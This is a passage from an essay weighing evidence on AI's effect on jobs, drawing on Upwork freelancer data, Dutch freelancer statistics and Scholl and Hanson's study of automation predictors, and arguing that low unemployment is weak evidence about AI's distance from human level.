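In the first Stanford study, employment had changed more than pay. In Alex Imas and colleagues' model, wages fall first, but employers rarely cut current employees' pay. Freelancers' prices can change with every contract, so freelance work is a better place to look for falling pay.

### Freelancers

Clients can stop hiring freelancers without dismissing anyone, so freelancers may feel the effects of AI before employees do. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%.

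Clients who still hired someone also moved toward cheaper freelancers. A freelancer's education, experience and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who would get the job, and the hourly rate became more useful. One possible reason is that clients expect AI to bring almost anyone's work up to an acceptable level, and so see less point in paying for experience.

More recent counts show much larger falls. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese report from October, cites figures from the data company Vollna. They show that Upwork listings fell in 2025 by 32% for writing, 20% for translation and 27% for IT and networking. In the first half of 2026, entry-level listings fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. Upwork's managers have said that AI is hurting contracts worth $500 or less, a range that includes most of the projects in the Remote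 Labor Index.

These raw counts probably overstate the effect of AI. A market that shrinks by 19% in half a year may be losing clients to other websites or because of a weak economy. The ten-point difference between entry-level jobs and the whole market is better evidence, although it depends on how clients label their listings.

AI also creates freelance work. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, but the average income from each fell by 13%, Huxiu reports. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. These findings can both be true because "AI-related" covers more kinds of work than generative AI and creative production, from short videos to customer-service software. OpenAI and Upwork also benefit from good news about AI and freelancing.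 The new work helps a translator who has lost clients only if she can do some of it.

Outside the United States, other changes can obscure AI's effect on jobs. In the Netherlands, the number of young freelancers in creative and language occupations fell from 13,000 to 11,000 in a year, much more steeply than the number of freelancers as a whole. But the government had also begun to enforce its rules against disguised employment more strictly, and the Dutch statistics office doesn't say whether AI played a part.

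### Is this different from earlier automation?

Machines were replacing some kinds of work long before language models, so an effect on jobs isn't by itself a sign of human-level AI. Robin Hanson, whose survey of AI researchers suggested slow progress, looked for a change in the kinds of jobs being automated, which he would expect to see if a new kind of technology were taking over.

In *Testing The Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, Scholl and Hanson (2019) used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019. They tried to predict the level of automation from 251 job features. The best 25 features explained about 55% of the differences in automation between jobs. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation explained only about 15%.

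The job features that helped predict automation were those one would expect for ordinary machinery, such as whether equipment sets the pace of the work. These predictors stayed the same for twenty years, while jobs changed to become more suitable for automation. Scholl and Hanson concluded that there had been no automation revolution so far, despite the excitement about deep learning. They also found that greater automation had not reduced a job's pay or employment.

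The study is better evidence about which jobs machines took over than about how much automation there was overall. Hanson concedes in *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, that changes in how people describe automation may have hidden a rise in its overall level. An office that seemed highly automated in 1999 might have seemed only moderately so in 2019, because people had got used to computers. But a Bureau of Labor Statistics article reached a conclusion similar to the study's from employment figures, which don't have this problem. It found little sign that occupations that writers often cite as threatened by automation had begun to lose jobs faster.

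Both studies cover the period before ChatGPT. The fall in demand for writers and translators, and the growing gap for young people in exposed office jobs, suggest the pattern may now have changed. This work needs little machinery, and few people would have called it routine. Repeating Scholl and Hanson's test with reports from after 2022 could show whether the old features still predict which jobs become automated. If they don't, that would be better evidence of a new kind of automation than the unemployment rate is.

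AI's effect on jobs does not show how close AI is to human level. A system could take most translation work without being able to learn another job. Statistical programs had begun to take such work before anyone called them general. Conversely, a system that could do every desk task might barely affect employment in its first year, while companies decided whether to trust it. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that human-level AI is far away. It is much better evidence that employers have not yet found a general substitute for office workers at a price they are willing to pay.
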